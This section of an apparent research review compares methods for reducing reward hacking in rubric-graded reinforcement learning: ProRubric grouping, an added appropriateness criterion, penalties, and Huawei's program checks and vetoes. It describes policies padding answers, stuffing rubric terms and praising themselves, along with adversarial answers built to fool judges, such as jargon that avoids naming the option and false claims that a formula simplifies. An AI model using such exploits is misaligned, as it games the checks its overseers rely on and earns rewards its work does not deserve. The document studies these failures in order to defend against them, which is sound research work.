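Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost. This is the cleanest comparison in any of the four papers, because the criteria, the judge and the training data stayed the same. In medicine, the more elaborate parts of ProRubric added little. Asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 worked equally well, and at 8B it did slightly better (47.6 against 45.8, with 29.5 for the weighted sum). A version of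 ProRubric with partial credit for each group also matched the all-or-nothing version, so the team doesn't claim that all-or-nothing groups are better. In all of these versions, no criterion earns points by itself.

The team also tried changes that kept the weighted sum. A strong penalty for drifting away from the starting model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but only because the policy hardly learned anything. Coverage ended at 28.4. Fine-tuning on RubricHub's example answers without reinforcement learning scored 66.3, higher than the untrained model, which suggests the data didn't cause the problem.

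The advantage of grouping depends more on the subject than on the choice of judge. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, also scored the grouped rewards above the weighted sum (14.4), although it put word-for-word grouping (22.4) ahead of ProRubric (20.3). In science, the weighted sum lost 11.2 points on a similar measure. Word-for-word grouping and the single overall score each recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Science criteria often require a derivation, and the team suggests that judging many of them together, word for word, overburdens the judge.

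### One added criterion, tested directly

The same paper comes closest of the four to a controlled test of patching. The team added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as it did from regrouping the criteria. With ProRubric, it rose from 36.8 to 43.1. Coverage stayed the same or improved. By DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores, adding a criterion and changing how criteria combine seem to work better together than either does alone. But GPT-5.6-luna scored the combination at 22.6, about the same as word-for-word grouping alone.

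The team doesn't count the added criterion as part of its method, because it nearly duplicates the physician criteria that measure success. A patch against an exploit seen in rollouts wouldn't usually have that advantage. The criterion also carried far more weight than a typical penalty. Its weight was the rubric's total divided by the number of groups ProRubric made for that question (two to five), which came to between 17% and 33% of the new total.

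The training judge applied the added item badly. It failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of those failures and found 52.0% unjustified. When the team inserted extra rubric terms into the answers, the failure rate rose to 81.7%, so the judge could detect stuffing. When they deleted the key recommendation, the rate rose only to 57.1%, about the same as after a harmless paraphrase (56.3%), so the item did not protect the most important advice. Evidently, an added item can be useful even with a very inaccurate judge, if the judge fails padded answers more often than clean ones.

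In a second experiment, the team turned the criteria about needless tests, 2.6% of the total, into penalties of −1. They also tripled the weight of critical items and gave formatting items and duplicates no weight. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before. Positive items in the paper's sample rubric are worth 7 to 10 points, so a penalty of 1 was probably too small to change the policy's behavior. Because the team changed several weights at once, the result doesn't show the effect of the penalties alone.

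The paper also shows that a team patching its rubric during training has little time to act. In a repeat of the medical runs, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, or about 25,600 answers, and ended at 23.8. A team that first inspected the rollouts at step 100 would have found that most of the decline had already happened. Under ProRubric, the score was still 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3. Changing the combination rule therefore gives a team more time to find exploits, but the team still has to look for them.

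ProRubric doesn't stop padding, because points still add up across groups. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, against 3,000 for the untrained model and 11,700 for the weighted sum. The team found that correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for still raised the ordinary medical reward by 22.7 points, and they conclude that ProRubric reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. They did not test self-praise, but a patch for it would fit into the failure clauses, for example "Fails if the answer describes its advice instead of giving it".

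### Checking by program and showing the judge less

The remaining remedy aims to reduce judge error. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, researchers at Huawei trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images, with rubrics whose items are graded in one of two ways. If an item concerns a specific value, such as a time or a chart label, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy it. A judge grades the remaining items using a written reference. It doesn't see the image, because it might then work out the answer itself and credit the trained model for it.

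The team handles severe faults outside the weighted sum. An answer scores 0 if it fails an essential item, gets stuck repeating itself, mixes languages or exceeds the length limit. These rules work like the vetoes Huang and colleagues used against self-praise, and a team could add a self-praise veto to the list.

The team tested the reward's resistance to cheating by writing 1,000 bad answers of four kinds and measuring how often the system wrongly gave them credit. The table shows the three kinds that most often received credit. The adversarial answers use tricks the team found by searching for weaknesses in its own judge.

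| Version of the system | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Judge sees the image | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Model sees the correct values | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program checks | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

All four versions were between 94.6% and 95.3% accurate on ordinary answers, so a team that tested its judge only on those would have seen no reason to prefer any of them. The improvements on bad answers were modest.

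In the paper, the team also trained the judge before training the policy. Training it on verdicts combined from several stronger models raised its accuracy on individual items from 71.7% to 95.0%. They did not train a policy against the untrained judge, so the better judge's effect on reward hacking is unknown.

The policy results also provide little evidence about hacking. The method beat a reward that checks only the final answer by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. For both methods, the team reported the checkpoint that did best on those same benchmarks. They didn't train a policy with an ordinary rubric reward, so the gain could come from using a rubric rather than from the protections. They also didn't test added penalties for particular exploits or an evolving rubric, and they didn't run the method without its rules for severe faults.

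The adversarial answers describe the correct option in technical jargon without naming it, claim that a long formula simplifies to the right result, or reason well and then choose the wrong option. The full method still credited 18.0% of the items when given these answers. The program checks could also be fooled, because a language model still has to extract the value. The system wrongly credited 21.4% of the items that went through extraction and 13.7% of those that the judge marked directly, though the two groups contain different items.

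Programs could check 61% of the items in the judge's test set, but open-ended advice has fewer values to extract. For one item in the runner's rubric, a model could list the warning signs that an answer names, without seeing the rubric's list, and a program could compare the two lists. The answer that promises "every warning sign that calls for a doctor" would produce an empty list and earn no points. An answer that named swelling and locking without explaining either would still earn the points, so this check would still reward keyword lists.
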